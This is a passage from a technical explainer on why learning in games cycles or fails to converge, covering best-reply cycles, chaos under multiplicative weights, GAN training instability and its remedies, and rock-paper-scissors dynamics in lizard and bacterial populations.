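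Their simulations could only test this on small games, because a game in which ten players each have ten actions has 100 billion payoffs. They simulated games with two players and 50 actions each, three players with 12, four with 6 and five with 4, starting from 500 random states for each setting. The results matched the theory well for two players and less closely for five. They counted a run as chaotic if it had reached neither a fixed point nor a cycle after 500,000 steps. Some runs look chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settle, so this method may slightly overstate how common permanent chaos is.

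### Counting best-reply cycles

Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2019), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, found a way to estimate the chance of convergence from the payoffs alone. They let two players take turns to choose the best reply to each other's last action. This process ends either at an equilibrium in fixed actions or in a cycle, such as the four steps of matching pennies or the six steps of Shapley's game. If $C$ is the number of actions that each player uses on cycles and $n_1$ is the number of equilibria in fixed actions, the share of best-reply cycles is

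$$F = \frac{C}{C + n_1}.$$

A game with one four-step cycle, where each player uses two actions, and one equilibrium in fixed actions has $F = 2/3$.

Pangallo and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with 20 actions per player and uncorrelated payoffs. They tested six learning rules from 100 starting points in each game: reinforcement learning, fictitious play, the replicator dynamic, experience-weighted attraction with and without noise, and a rule whose players anticipate their opponent's next change. None of these rules simply follows best replies, but $F$ predicted how often they failed to converge. The weighted $R^2$, which would be 1 for a perfect prediction, was 0.78 for fictitious play and about 0.84 for the others.

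A simple count explains why cycles take over as games grow. With $N$ actions per player and uncorrelated payoffs, the average number of cycles on which each player uses $k$ actions is

$$\binom{N}{k}^2 \frac{k!\,(k-1)!}{N^{2k}}.$$

Setting $k = 1$ gives the average number of equilibria in fixed actions, which is exactly 1 for every $N$. In games with two actions, the average number of cycles is 1/8. But for large $N$ and small $k$, the formula is close to $1/k$. Since each such cycle uses $k$ actions, every cycle length adds about one action to $C$ on average, and larger games allow more lengths. With 30 actions, 84% of games have at least one cycle and 36% have no equilibrium in fixed actions. The average $F$ is 0.70.

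Cycles are even more common when players have opposed interests. When the correlation between players' payoffs was −0.7, about 70% of runs failed to converge with four actions per player, and nearly all failed with eight. When payoffs were positively correlated, almost every run converged, even in large games. Fictitious play was the exception and often converged in large competitive games. But Pangallo and colleagues judged its convergence by the frequencies of past actions, which can converge while the players keep switching actions.

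Learning can also fail to converge in games without best-reply cycles. In such games with one equilibrium in fixed actions, about 35% of runs failed to settle. In one example under the replicator dynamic, a player earning 0.25 could earn 1.60 from its best reply or 0.29 from another action. But the best reply's share has fallen to about $10^{-53}$ by then, so the other action takes over before that share can grow, and play stays in a cycle.

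These percentages describe random games, and real games are not random. Pangallo and colleagues compare their method with Robert May's work on random ecosystems, which become less stable as they grow. Many large real ecosystems persist, so ecologists had to work out what makes them different. Random games likewise give a baseline for judging whether some feature of a real system makes learning more stable. Pangallo and colleagues also tested only six rules, which describe how people, animals and populations behave, and left out algorithms designed to converge.

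### Why small differences grow under multiplicative weights

Simulations can suggest chaos, but Cheung and Piliouras proved it for multiplicative weights by tracking the volume of a set of starting points as the players learn. Measured in the players' scores, this volume stays constant under the replicator dynamic but changes under multiplicative weights, and the game of matching pennies shows why.

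Let $a = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $b = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, where $p$ and $q$ are again the probabilities of heads. These are the differences between each player's scores for heads and tails, multiplied by the step size. One step of multiplicative weights changes them to

$$a' = a + 2\varepsilon(2q-1), \qquad b' = b - 2\varepsilon(2p-1).$$

The area of a tiny block of states is multiplied by the determinant of the matrix of derivatives:

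$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4\varepsilon q(1-q) \\ -4\varepsilon p(1-p) & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1 + 16\varepsilon^2\, p(1-p)\,q(1-q).$$

This is greater than 1 whenever both players use both actions. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the area grows by 6.25% per step at the equilibrium, so it doubles in about 11 steps. At $p = 0.6$, $q = 0.7$, it grows by 5.04% per step. Growth slows near the edge of the square, where one of the probabilities is close to zero.

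In a general two-player zero-sum game, one step multiplies the volume by about $1 + C\varepsilon^2$, where $C$ is the variance of the part of the payoff that depends on the combination of the players' actions, after removing the average effect of each action. $C$ is positive except in special cases, such as when a player has effectively stopped randomising. If volume keeps growing exponentially, the distance between some points in the block must grow exponentially too. Cheung and Piliouras showed that this also happens in networks of zero-sum games and when players use different or slowly decreasing step sizes.

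Cheung's earlier proof that multiplicative weights pushes some probability below any positive floor requires an equilibrium that uses every action. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* uses the growth in volume to reach a similar result without that condition. It applies to zero-sum games where the actions interact. If a specification requires every probability to stay above some small floor, a block of starting points grows exponentially in volume for as long as it stays inside the permitted region, provided the step size is small enough. But payoffs are bounded, so each score can change by only a limited amount per step and the block's width grows at most linearly. Its volume therefore can't keep growing exponentially, and some point in the block must eventually leave the region. Since the block can be as small as we like, every permitted state has starting points arbitrarily close to it that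 lead play below the floor.

A small change to the rule reverses this growth. Under optimistic multiplicative weights, each player counts the latest payoffs twice and subtracts the payoffs from the round before, which amounts to assuming that the latest trend will continue. In zero-sum games, this rule shrinks volume, and earlier work had already shown that it can converge. But *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* proves that the benefit does not carry over to coordination games in which both players always receive the same payoff:

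| Rule | Volume in zero-sum games | Volume in these coordination games |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | Grows | Shrinks |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Shrinks | Grows |

A designer who knows the type of game can choose the rule to suit it. Even then, shrinking volume alone does not prove convergence, because a block can become thinner in one direction while stretching in another.

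### When players know only their own payoffs

A rule that converges in every game would avoid this trade-off. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved some of the earliest results against such rules in 2003 (recounted in Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, 2022). Hart and Mas-Colell studied uncoupled rules, under which a player may respond to the others' strategies but not to their payoffs. Fictitious play, the replicator dynamic and multiplicative weights are all uncoupled.

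Jordan's game, in which three players in a ring each respond to one neighbour, shows why it matters that players do not know each other's payoffs. Suppose they follow a smooth uncoupled rule that depends only on their current strategies and has every Nash equilibrium of every game as a rest point. Player $i$ is indifferent between heads and tails whenever its neighbour plays heads half the time. At any such state where every action has positive probability, the other two players' payoffs can be changed to make them indifferent too. The state is an equilibrium of the changed game, so player $i$'s strategy cannot change there. Because player $i$ does not respond to the others' payoffs, its strategy cannot change at the same state in Jordan's game either.

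Near the equilibrium of Jordan's game, player $i$'s movement can therefore depend only on its neighbour's gap from equilibrium, to a first approximation:

$$\frac{dd_i}{dt} = c_i\,d_{i-1}.$$

The possible growth rates $\lambda$ of the gaps satisfy $\lambda^3 = c_1c_2c_3$. If this product is not zero, at least one of its three cube roots has a positive real part, so almost every small disturbance grows. If it is zero, the approximation gives no exponential return to equilibrium. This holds for every choice of the numbers $c_i$, so no smooth uncoupled rule of this kind can make all nearby play converge to the equilibrium at an exponential rate.

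A learning rule can avoid this problem by using randomness. Milionis and colleagues note that in 2006 Hart and Mas-Colell found an uncoupled random rule that converges almost surely to approximate equilibria.

### The impossibility theorem

Milionis and colleagues proved a broader result, which holds even if every player knows all the payoffs. For at least one game, no continuous, deterministic rule that depends only on the current state can make all play converge, in a strong sense, to the set of Nash equilibria.

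Their game is a variant of rock-paper-scissors that Kohlberg and Mertens published in 1986. Its equilibria form a continuous loop with six straight sides in the four-dimensional space of strategies. The proof depends on this shape. The space of strategies has no holes, so any loop in it can be shrunk to a point without leaving the space. If a learning rule drew the whole space steadily into the loop of equilibria, it would carry this shrinking process into a thin ring around the loop. But a loop that runs once round the ring can't shrink to a point there. Some states must therefore stay away from the equilibria, and Milionis and colleagues proved that these include a rest point that is not an equilibrium.

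Accepting approximate equilibria does not always help. At an $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by switching strategy. With payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, Milionis and colleagues found games where no rule of this type converges to the approximate equilibria for $\epsilon$ up to about 0.09. The result still holds after small changes to the games' payoffs, so these games are not isolated exceptions.

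### Convergent rules that are too hard to compute

The impossibility theorem for exact equilibria is limited in two ways. Biggar and colleagues point out that it depends on a degenerate game, one in which numerical coincidences give some mixed strategy more best responses than usual. Almost all games are non-degenerate. The theorem also requires the rule to treat all equilibria on the connected loop alike, so it does not rule out a learning rule that leads every state to one chosen equilibrium.

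Such rules do exist. The simplest moves every state straight towards one chosen Nash equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues also constructed a more elaborate family for non-degenerate games. It divides the space of strategies into regions, each associated with a different equilibrium, and blends the directions of movement near the boundaries.

Players must do a very hard calculation to follow these rules. Under the straight-line rule, the direction of a single step gives a line that contains an equilibrium, and Biggar and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm for finding an equilibrium on a known line. If players could compute the step efficiently, they could therefore find a Nash equilibrium efficiently. This would imply P = PPAD, where P is the class of problems that computers can solve in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and PPAD is a class whose hardest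 problems include finding a Nash equilibrium.

For the more elaborate family, computing a step efficiently would give a fast random test of whether a game has only one equilibrium. The test would pick a random state and check whether the line along which the rule moves it contains an equilibrium. If it does, the game almost certainly has no others. Such a test would imply NP = RP, meaning fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions computers can check quickly.

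Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no learning rule with efficiently computable steps converges in every game unless P equals PPAD. The known hardness of finding equilibria does not prove this, because a rule could have easy steps but need exponentially many of them. They did prove that if such a rule also had an easily computed progress measure, a function that changes in one direction at every step until play reaches equilibrium, then PPAD would equal CLS, a class most researchers believe is smaller.

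Biggar and colleagues also explain why the full conjecture may be hard to prove. A natural strategy would be to query a supposed convergent rule for its next step at many states and use the answers to find an equilibrium. They show that, if P and PPAD differ, an adversary can give answers that reveal nothing useful and still match some convergent rule. A universal rule that takes little computation therefore remains possible in principle, but all the convergent rules they describe require the players to solve the game before they start learning.

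### Games where learning does converge

Convergence is much easier to guarantee in games with special structure. Pangallo and colleagues list five classes in which most learning rules converge to a Nash equilibrium or to a correlated equilibrium, a generalisation that lets players coordinate through a shared signal:

| Class | Defining property |
|---|---|
| Potential games | A single function changes by exactly the gain or loss of any player who switches alone |
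| Dominance-solvable games | Repeatedly removing actions that are always worse than another leaves one outcome |
| Coordination games | Players do best by coordinating their actions |
| Supermodular games | Actions have an order, and when one player moves up, the others gain more from moving up |
| Weakly acyclic games | From any combination of actions, some series of improvements by single players leads to an equilibrium |

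In a potential game, every improvement by one player raises the value of the same function, so a series of improvements can't return to its start. Matching pennies has no such function, because each of the four switches in its cycle raises the switching player's payoff by 2, and the function would have to rise by 8 yet end at its original value. Congestion games, which economists use as simple models of traffic, have such a function. Even in these games, multiplicative weights converges with very small steps but can become chaotic with larger ones.

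Robinson showed that when players use fictitious play in a zero-sum game, their frequencies of play converge. The same is true in two-player games where one player has only two actions. In zero-sum games, optimistic rules and some related methods can make the strategies themselves converge.

Designers of online auctions or internet routing can sometimes choose both the game and the learning rule, so they can aim for one of these combinations. But a large game that only roughly fits a convergent class may still have many cycles. Pangallo and colleagues tested this by gradually turning random games into potential games. At 80% of the full adjustment, the average share of best-reply cycles was 5% in games with three actions per player, but 35% in games with 50.

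## Why does GAN training oscillate, and what has stopped it?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce realistic data, usually images, through a game between two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into samples, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish those samples from real data. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the method in 2014, and users soon found that training often failed to settle.

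Each network's strategy is its list of parameters, which can number in the millions. In the zero-sum version of the game, the generator changes its parameters $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta, \psi)$, and the discriminator changes its parameters $\psi$ to raise it. At the Nash equilibrium, the generator reproduces the distribution of the real data and the discriminator can only guess whether a sample is real. Both networks learn by gradient steps, each making a small change to its parameters in the direction that improves its own result fastest, given the other's current parameters.

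Training can fail in three ways, according to *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026). The parameters may diverge, the generator may produce only a few kinds of sample (mode collapse), or the networks may cycle around the equilibrium.

### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the game to two numbers. In their Dirac-GAN, every real data point is 0 and the generator always outputs the number $\theta$. The discriminator gives a point $x$ the score $\psi x$, where a higher score means "more likely fake". With the simplest loss,

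$$L(\theta, \psi) = \theta\psi,$$

and the only equilibrium is $\theta = \psi = 0$.

Suppose $\theta = 1$ and $\psi = 0$. The generator's output lies to the right of the data, so the discriminator raises $\psi$, and the positive slope pushes the generator left. But $\psi$ keeps rising as long as $\theta$ is positive, so the slope is steepest when the generator reaches the data. The generator overshoots, and the same thing happens on the other side.

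If both players take a step of size $h$ at the same time, the updates are

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - h\psi_t, \qquad \psi_{t+1} = \psi_t + h\theta_t.$$

When we square and add these, the cross terms cancel:

$$\theta_{t+1}^2 + \psi_{t+1}^2 = (1 + h^2)(\theta_t^2 + \psi_t^2).$$

Each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+h^2}$. With $h = 0.1$, the players circle the equilibrium about eight times in 500 steps, and their distance from it grows twelvefold. As with multiplicative weights, smaller steps only slow the drift. With $h = 0.01$, the distance grows by 28% over eight laps. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the path is a circle, like the closed orbits of matching pennies.

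The instability in this small example can also arise when GANs are trained on images. In 2017 Nagarajan and Kolter proved that GAN training converges from starting points near the equilibrium if the data are spread smoothly over the whole space. Mescheder and colleagues replied that images instead lie close to a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. The discriminator can keep a slope at right angles to that surface without doing worse in the game, and that slope pushes a correct generator off the data, as in the Dirac-GAN.

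### Taking turns

The smallest change is to let the discriminator respond to the generator's new position:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - h\psi_t, \qquad \psi_{t+1} = \psi_t + h\theta_{t+1}.$$

These alternating updates keep the quantity $\theta^2 - h\theta\psi + \psi^2$ exactly constant. For any step size $h$ below 2, this confines the players to an ellipse around the equilibrium, so they neither converge to it nor diverge from it. With $h = 0.1$ and a start at $\theta = 1$, $\psi = 0$, their distance from the equilibrium always stays between 0.98 and 1.03.

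Alternating updates therefore bound the motion but don't stop it. In *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) found the same bounded cycling in a wider class of zero-sum games. They also proved that each player's total regret stays below a fixed limit, even though play never settles.

### Penalising the discriminator's slope

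A gradient penalty removes the cause of the overshoot by charging the discriminator for having a slope at all. In the Dirac-GAN the charge is $\frac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$, where $\gamma$ sets its strength, and the discriminator's update becomes

$$\psi_{t+1} = \psi_t + h(\theta_t - \gamma\psi_t).$$

The extra term acts like friction. For $\gamma$ below 2, simultaneous steps still spiral, but each one multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1 - h\gamma + h^2}$ on average, which is less than 1 whenever $\gamma$ is larger than $h$. With $h = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the distance falls to roughly 1% of its starting value within 100 steps. At $\gamma = 2$ the rotation disappears.

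For real networks, Mescheder and colleagues proposed penalising the squared slope at either real samples ($R_1$) or generated samples ($R_2$). They proved that training with either penalty converges, but only if it starts close enough to an equilibrium, the learning rate is small enough, and the generator can reproduce the data exactly.

The penalty has to pull the slope towards zero. A popular earlier method, the Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty, pulls the size of the slope towards 1, so the discriminator still pushes the generator when the generator is already correct. Mescheder and colleagues found that this method does not converge on the Dirac-GAN. Adding random noise to the data makes training converge with the original GAN loss, but has no effect on the plain product $\theta\psi$.

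### Looking one step ahead

The extragradient method, which Korpelevich published in 1976, leaves the game alone and changes the learning rule. Each player works out where both would be after an ordinary step, measures the gradient there, and then applies that gradient from its original position. In the Dirac-GAN this gives

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - h(\psi_t + h\theta_t), \qquad \psi_{t+1} = \psi_t + h(\theta_t - h\psi_t).$$

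Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, calculated that each step multiplies the squared distance by $1 - h^2 + h^4$. With $h = 0.1$, the distance shrinks about twelvefold in 500 steps, almost exactly the factor by which it grows under simultaneous steps.

Extragradient needs two gradient calculations per step. Optimistic steps avoid the second one by reusing the previous gradient, in the same way as optimistic multiplicative weights:

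$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - 2h\psi_t + h\psi_{t-1}, \qquad \psi_{t+1} = \psi_t + 2h\theta_t - h\theta_{t-1}.$$

Optimistic steps do about as well in this example, leaving 8% of the starting distance after 500 steps. *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) proved that in bilinear games, where the loss is linear in each player's parameters, they end up near an equilibrium, at a distance that depends on the step size. *Interaction Matters* (2018) improved this result by showing that they converge exponentially at a fixed step size.

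In a convex-concave game, the loss is convex for the player lowering it and concave for the player raising it. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) extended extragradient's convergence guarantee from these games to a somewhat wider class. GANs built from neural networks generally fall outside both classes. Their training also estimates each gradient from a small random batch of data, and the resulting noise can stop extragradient from converging even in bilinear games.

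### Averaging the weights

Averaging leaves both the game and the learning rule unchanged. The networks train as usual, and a separate copy records the mean of their parameters. Adding up the generator's updates over $T$ steps shows when this helps:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\psi_t = \frac{\theta_0 - \theta_T}{hT}.$$

Under alternating updates, $\theta$ stays bounded, so the average of $\psi$ shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. The average of $\theta$ does too. Under simultaneous updates, $\theta$ grows exponentially, and the average eventually grows as well. With $h = 0.1$, the average lies 0.22 from the equilibrium after 500 steps and 1.4 after 1,000. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) studies alternating updates for players with restricted strategies. Its algorithm halves the step size whenever a running check shows that it is too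 large.

In practice, engineers prefer an exponential moving average, which gives older parameters less and less weight. Each step multiplies the old average by $\beta$ and adds $1-\beta$ times the new parameters. *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training* (Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues, 2018) showed that in the game $\theta\psi$ this average never converges, however close $\beta$ is to 1, but goes round a smaller loop than the parameters do. Under alternating updates with $h = 0.1$, the loop is about a tenth of the original size for $\beta = 0.99$ and a hundredth for $\beta = 0.999$.

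| Method in the Dirac-GAN, $h = 0.1$ | Distance after 500 steps from $\theta = 1$, $\psi = 0$ | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | 12 | Diverges |
| Alternating steps | 0.98 to 1.03 | Cycles within bounds |
| Simultaneous steps with penalty, $\gamma = 1$ | About $10^{-10}$ | Converges |
| Extragradient | 0.083 | Converges |
| Optimistic steps | 0.079 | Converges |
| Plain average of alternating steps | Below 0.05 | Average converges, players cycle |
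| Moving average of alternating steps, $\beta = 0.99$ | About 0.1 | Average cycles on a small loop |

Yazıcı and colleagues also tried these methods on real networks. When the data formed 16 separate clusters, an ordinary generator dropped some clusters and later recovered them, but lost others in the meantime. Adding a moving average brought the generated distribution closer to the data, reducing their distance measure from 0.0494 to 0.0431 in networks that already used optimistic steps and from 0.0363 to 0.0246 in networks that used a zero-centred gradient penalty. They concluded that these remedies do not necessarily stop the cycling outside simple games. But averaging also smooths out random noise in the gradients, so we can't tell from the improvement alone how much of the movement was cyclic.

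The plain average did worse in long runs on images because it kept including parameters from early in training, which were quite different from the later ones. Averaging two good sets of neural network parameters may produce a bad set, even though averaging many good strategies in a bilinear game produces a good strategy.

### Coming to rest in the wrong place

Suppose a remedy does bring training to a halt. Even a rest point that attracts all nearby play may not be an equilibrium. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, describe a family of zero-sum games in which this happens. One member has the loss

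$$f(x, y) = x^2 + 2xy + \tfrac{1}{2}y^2,$$

where one player chooses $x$ to lower $f$ and the other chooses $y$ to raise it. In continuous time, gradient steps follow

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -2x - 2y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = 2x + y.$$

Every path spirals into $(0, 0)$. But if $x$ stays at 0, the second player gains from any move, because $f(0, y) = \frac{1}{2}y^2$. Play converges to this point only because the first player reacts quickly. When $y$ rises, $x$ falls, which pushes $y$ back down before the second player can gain.

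The reverse failure is rarer in zero-sum games. Mazumdar and colleagues proved that an equilibrium attracts nearby play if each player's own loss curves upwards there. This result doesn't apply to the Dirac-GAN because $\theta\psi$ is linear in each player's parameter, so neither player's loss curves.

### Cycles that contain no solution

Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, changed the bilinear game very slightly:

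$$\Phi(x, y) = xy + \varepsilon\left(\tfrac{1}{2}y^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}y^4\right).$$

In continuous time, with $x$ lowering $\Phi$ and $y$ raising it, the squared distance $r^2 = x^2 + y^2$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,r^2 = 2\varepsilon\,(y^2 - y^4).$$

For small $\varepsilon$ the path is nearly a circle of radius $r$, on which $y^2$ averages $r^2/2$ and $y^4$ averages $3r^4/8$. The two effects balance when $r^2 = 4/3$. The path approaches this radius from either side, so there is a stable limit cycle about 1.15 from the centre, and it contains no rest points.

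Extragradient converges in the exact bilinear game but doesn't escape this cycle. Its inward pull on $\theta\psi$ is proportional to the step size, so it fades as the steps shrink. Hsieh and colleagues proved that, with suitably shrinking steps, simultaneous, alternating, extragradient and optimistic updates all eventually follow the same differential equation. In the bilinear game, that equation has only closed orbits, so even a weak pull can determine the outcome. When the equation has an attractor, any of these methods that starts nearby will probably converge to it.

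A second example does have a good, stable solution near $x = 0.08$, $y = 0.4$. But an unstable cycle surrounds it and repels paths that approach from outside, so the algorithms are unlikely to reach it. When Hsieh and colleagues averaged the whole path, the average converged to a point that was not a solution. Adam, a standard optimiser in GAN training, also failed in both games. The researchers caution that their examples have two parameters, and in 2020 it was an open question whether large GANs have such cycles.

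### GAN training since 2025

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, trained small networks on a dataset with 1,000 equally common types of image. With the $R_1$ penalty alone, training quickly diverged. $R_1$ is enough for local convergence, but the older proofs of this assume that training starts near the equilibrium, which is very unlikely in practice. Early on, a penalty at real samples has little effect on the discriminator's slope at generated samples, and that slope exploded in each failed run.

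Training was stable when $R_1$ and $R_2$ were used together. With the classic loss, however, the generator still produced only 693 of the 1,000 types, so stable training did not prevent mode collapse. Huang and colleagues got all 1,000 by combining $R_1$ and $R_2$ with a relativistic loss, which compares each generated sample with a real one instead of scoring it alone. They proved that this combination converges when training starts near equilibrium, but had only experimental evidence for training that starts far from it.

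This became R3GAN, a simpler design that drops many of the tricks earlier GANs relied on. On a standard set of face photographs, it achieved a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for the older StyleGAN2. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. Huang and colleagues did not test R3GAN on large text-to-image tasks. Others have since adopted it. For example, *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses it to generate images of embryos. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the field, still gives noise and zero-centred penalties as the two ways to ensure local convergence.

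*Controlled-Minimax* (Luo, Chen and Zhu, October 2026) treats training as a physical system and adds friction to it. It proves that if the friction is strong enough, the speed at which the parameters change decays exponentially near an equilibrium. This limits how far the parameters can still travel, but it doesn't determine where they stop, because in equations of this kind any state with zero speed is a rest point. The proof covers only continuous time, and the paper leaves the stability of the actual step-by-step algorithm to future work.

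### Judging the output instead

Researchers rarely know whether a large GAN has converged. Mescheder and colleagues noted that no measure reliably detects non-convergence in high-dimensional problems, so they measured it only on two-dimensional data and judged their image networks by the samples they generated. Yazıcı and colleagues scored their networks every 10,000 steps and reported the best point, and Gidel and colleagues reported each method's best score.

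This standard can accept a system that never settles. In the Dirac-GAN, the generator is perfect whenever $\theta = 0$. If training follows a circular path, this happens twice per lap, when the discriminator's slope is steepest and the generator is moving fastest. Saving the generator at either point gives a perfect network, even though the training run will never converge.

This is reasonable for image generation, because the user receives a saved copy that no longer learns, and its quality doesn't depend on what the training process would have done next. Luo and colleagues came closer to a standard for the process itself by also reporting how much the FID varied during the seventh and last day of training. On one set of small images, their best setting scored 2.91 with a range of 0.02, against 3.37 with a range of 0.24 for the ordinary method. But the range describes only the images over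 a single day, and the parameters could keep moving without changing the score.

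## What do rock-paper-scissors populations show about lasting cycles?

Unlike a GAN, a population of animals or bacteria has no saved copies, so if one type dies out at a low point, the cycle can't bring it back. The cycle therefore lasts only if every type survives its low points.

### Three types of male lizard

Male side-blotched lizards in California come in three types with different throat colours. Orange males are very aggressive and hold large territories. Blue males hold smaller territories and guard their mates. Yellow males hold no territory, look like females and sneak onto other males' territories to mate.

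Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively studied these lizards on a 250-metre sandstone outcrop from 1990 to 1995. Their 1996 paper, which Hilbe (2025) reproduces in part in *An introduction to evolutionary game theory*, estimated how a male's access to females changed with each neighbour of another type:

| Male | Neighbour | Gain per neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Orange | Blue | 1.10 females to himself (1993) |
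| Yellow | Orange | 0.23 females to himself and 0.54 shared (1992) |
| Blue | Yellow | 0.25 shared females |

Blue males were common in 1991, orange in 1992, yellow in 1993 and 1994, and blue again in 1995. This order fits rock-paper-scissors, but one cycle can't show whether the swings were growing, shrinking or steady.

In *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017) fitted the replicator dynamic to 25 years of counts, plus 14 years of counts from three deliberately disturbed populations. The fitted dynamic reproduced the four- to five-year oscillations seen in the field. In the fitted payoffs, each type does worst against its own kind, so when one type is common, either of the other two can spread from small numbers. The dynamic also has a strong attractor at which all three types are present. Temperature and population density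 also affected each type's share of the population, so the game alone doesn't explain the timing of the cycles.

### Bacteria on plates and in flasks

In 2002 biologists at Stanford and Yale set up the same kind of game with three strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. One strain makes a toxin, one is sensitive to it and one is resistant. The toxic strain kills the sensitive one. The sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, because the changes that keep the toxin out also make it harder to take in nutrients. The resistant strain outgrows the toxic one, which is slowed by carrying the toxin genes.

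The biologists grew the three strains together in three environments and moved a sample to fresh food every day:

| Environment | Daily transfer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Static plate | A velvet cloth printed the colony onto a new plate with its pattern intact | All three strains persisted |
| Shaken flask | A drop of the mixed liquid went into a new flask | Only the resistant strain remained detectable |
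| Mixed plate | The same cloth, but pressed several times at different angles | Only the resistant strain remained detectable |

The mixed plates show that mixing, rather than the liquid, caused the extinctions in the flasks. There, the toxin reached sensitive cells everywhere and wiped them out. With no superior competitor left, the resistant strain then displaced the toxic strain. On the static plates, patches of each strain chased one another across the surface, so a strain that was losing in one place was gaining in another.

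The biologists stopped the experiment after a week, or about 66 generations, because sensitive cells had begun to mutate into new resistant ones, which changed how the strains competed. The experiment shows that local contact prevents a quick collapse, but not that the cycle would continue indefinitely. A 2004 study suggested that similar strains compete in the same way inside mice, though The Scientist's *Bacterial rock-paper-scissors* reported that some researchers were unconvinced.

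### The May-Leonard model

In 1975 Robert May and Warren Leonard published a model that helps to explain why mixed populations collapse. Three species with population sizes $u$, $v$ and $w$ compete in a circle:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = u(1-u-\alpha v-\beta w), \quad \frac{dv}{dt} = v(1-\beta u-v-\alpha w), \quad \frac{dw}{dt} = w(1-\alpha u-\beta v-w),$$

with $\beta < 1 < \alpha$. When the first species is alone at its normal size of 1, the second grows at the rate $1-\beta$ and the third shrinks at the rate $\alpha - 1$. The second species therefore replaces the first, the third replaces the second, and the first replaces the third.

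Suppose the first species dominates for a time $T$. The third, which dominated before it, shrinks by a factor of $e^{-(\alpha-1)T}$. When the second species takes over, the third starts to grow again, but it needs a time of

$$\frac{\alpha-1}{1-\beta}\,T$$

to recover. If $\alpha + \beta$ is greater than 2, this is longer than $T$, so each species dominates for longer than the one before. *Seasonal Forcing in Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Dynamics* (2026) gives the same dividing line. Above it, the path approaches a heteroclinic cycle, like the replicator dynamic in Shapley's game. Below it, the three species converge to a state of coexistence.

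With $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0.75$, each stay lasts twice as long as the previous one. If the first lasts 10 units of time, the rarest species declines roughly as follows:

| Stay | Length | Lowest share | Survivors in a population of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0.7% | 6,700 |
| Second | 20 | 0.005% | 45 |
| Third | 40 | 0.0000002% | 0.002 |

In the equations, a species can recover from two-thousandths of an individual, so the cycling continues forever. A real population of a million loses a species during the third period of dominance by one species. With a million times as many individuals, the species would survive that period and die out in the next. *Heteroclinic cycling and extinction in May-Leonard models with demographic stochasticity* (2021) studies how chance births and deaths affect the cycling. In well-mixed populations of $N$ individuals, the typical time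 to extinction grows only with the logarithm of $N$.

A finite population doesn't cycle forever, even in zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, where the loops are closed. Chance events move it from loop to loop until it reaches the edge, where at least one strategy has died out. This typically takes a time proportional to the population size $N$.

Gilpin (1975) argued in *Limit Cycles in Competition Communities* that if immigration or anything else prevents extinction, the three species must enter a true limit cycle. If newcomers of each species arrive at a rate of one per million inhabitants per unit of time, then with the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ above, the rarest species never falls much below two in a million and takes about 50 units of time to recover. The stays therefore stop lengthening at about 50 units of time.

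### How much movement is too much?

On the static plates, newcomers came from neighbouring patches. *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock-paper-scissors games* (Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey, 2007) simulated what happens when individuals move around more. Each site on a square grid was empty or held one individual of type A, B or C. Neighbours interacted at random. A killed B, B killed C, C killed A, and any type could reproduce into an empty site. Individuals could also swap places or move to an empty site. Mobility $M$ measured the fraction of the grid that one individual typically explored per unit of time.

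Reichenbach and colleagues ran the simulation 500 to 2,000 times per setting, on grids from 20 × 20 to 200 × 200. They recorded how often two types had died out after a time equal to the number of sites. As the grids grew, a sharp threshold emerged at $M = (4.5 \pm 0.5) \times 10^{-4}$, or about 0.045% of the grid. The probability of extinction tended to zero below this value, where the three types formed rotating spirals, and to one above it.

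The spirals' width grows with the square root of mobility. At the threshold, the spirals no longer fit on the grid, so the whole population moves through the cycle together, as in a shaken flask. For *E. coli* on a 10-centimetre dish, Reichenbach and colleagues put the threshold at about 500 square micrometres per second. Bacteria swimming in very soft gel can exceed 1,000, so an experimenter could test the prediction by varying the gel's firmness.

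Even below the threshold, chance will eventually eliminate a type in any finite population without mutation or immigration. But the expected time until this happens grows faster than population size, so for large populations it can exceed any period of practical interest.

### Permanence

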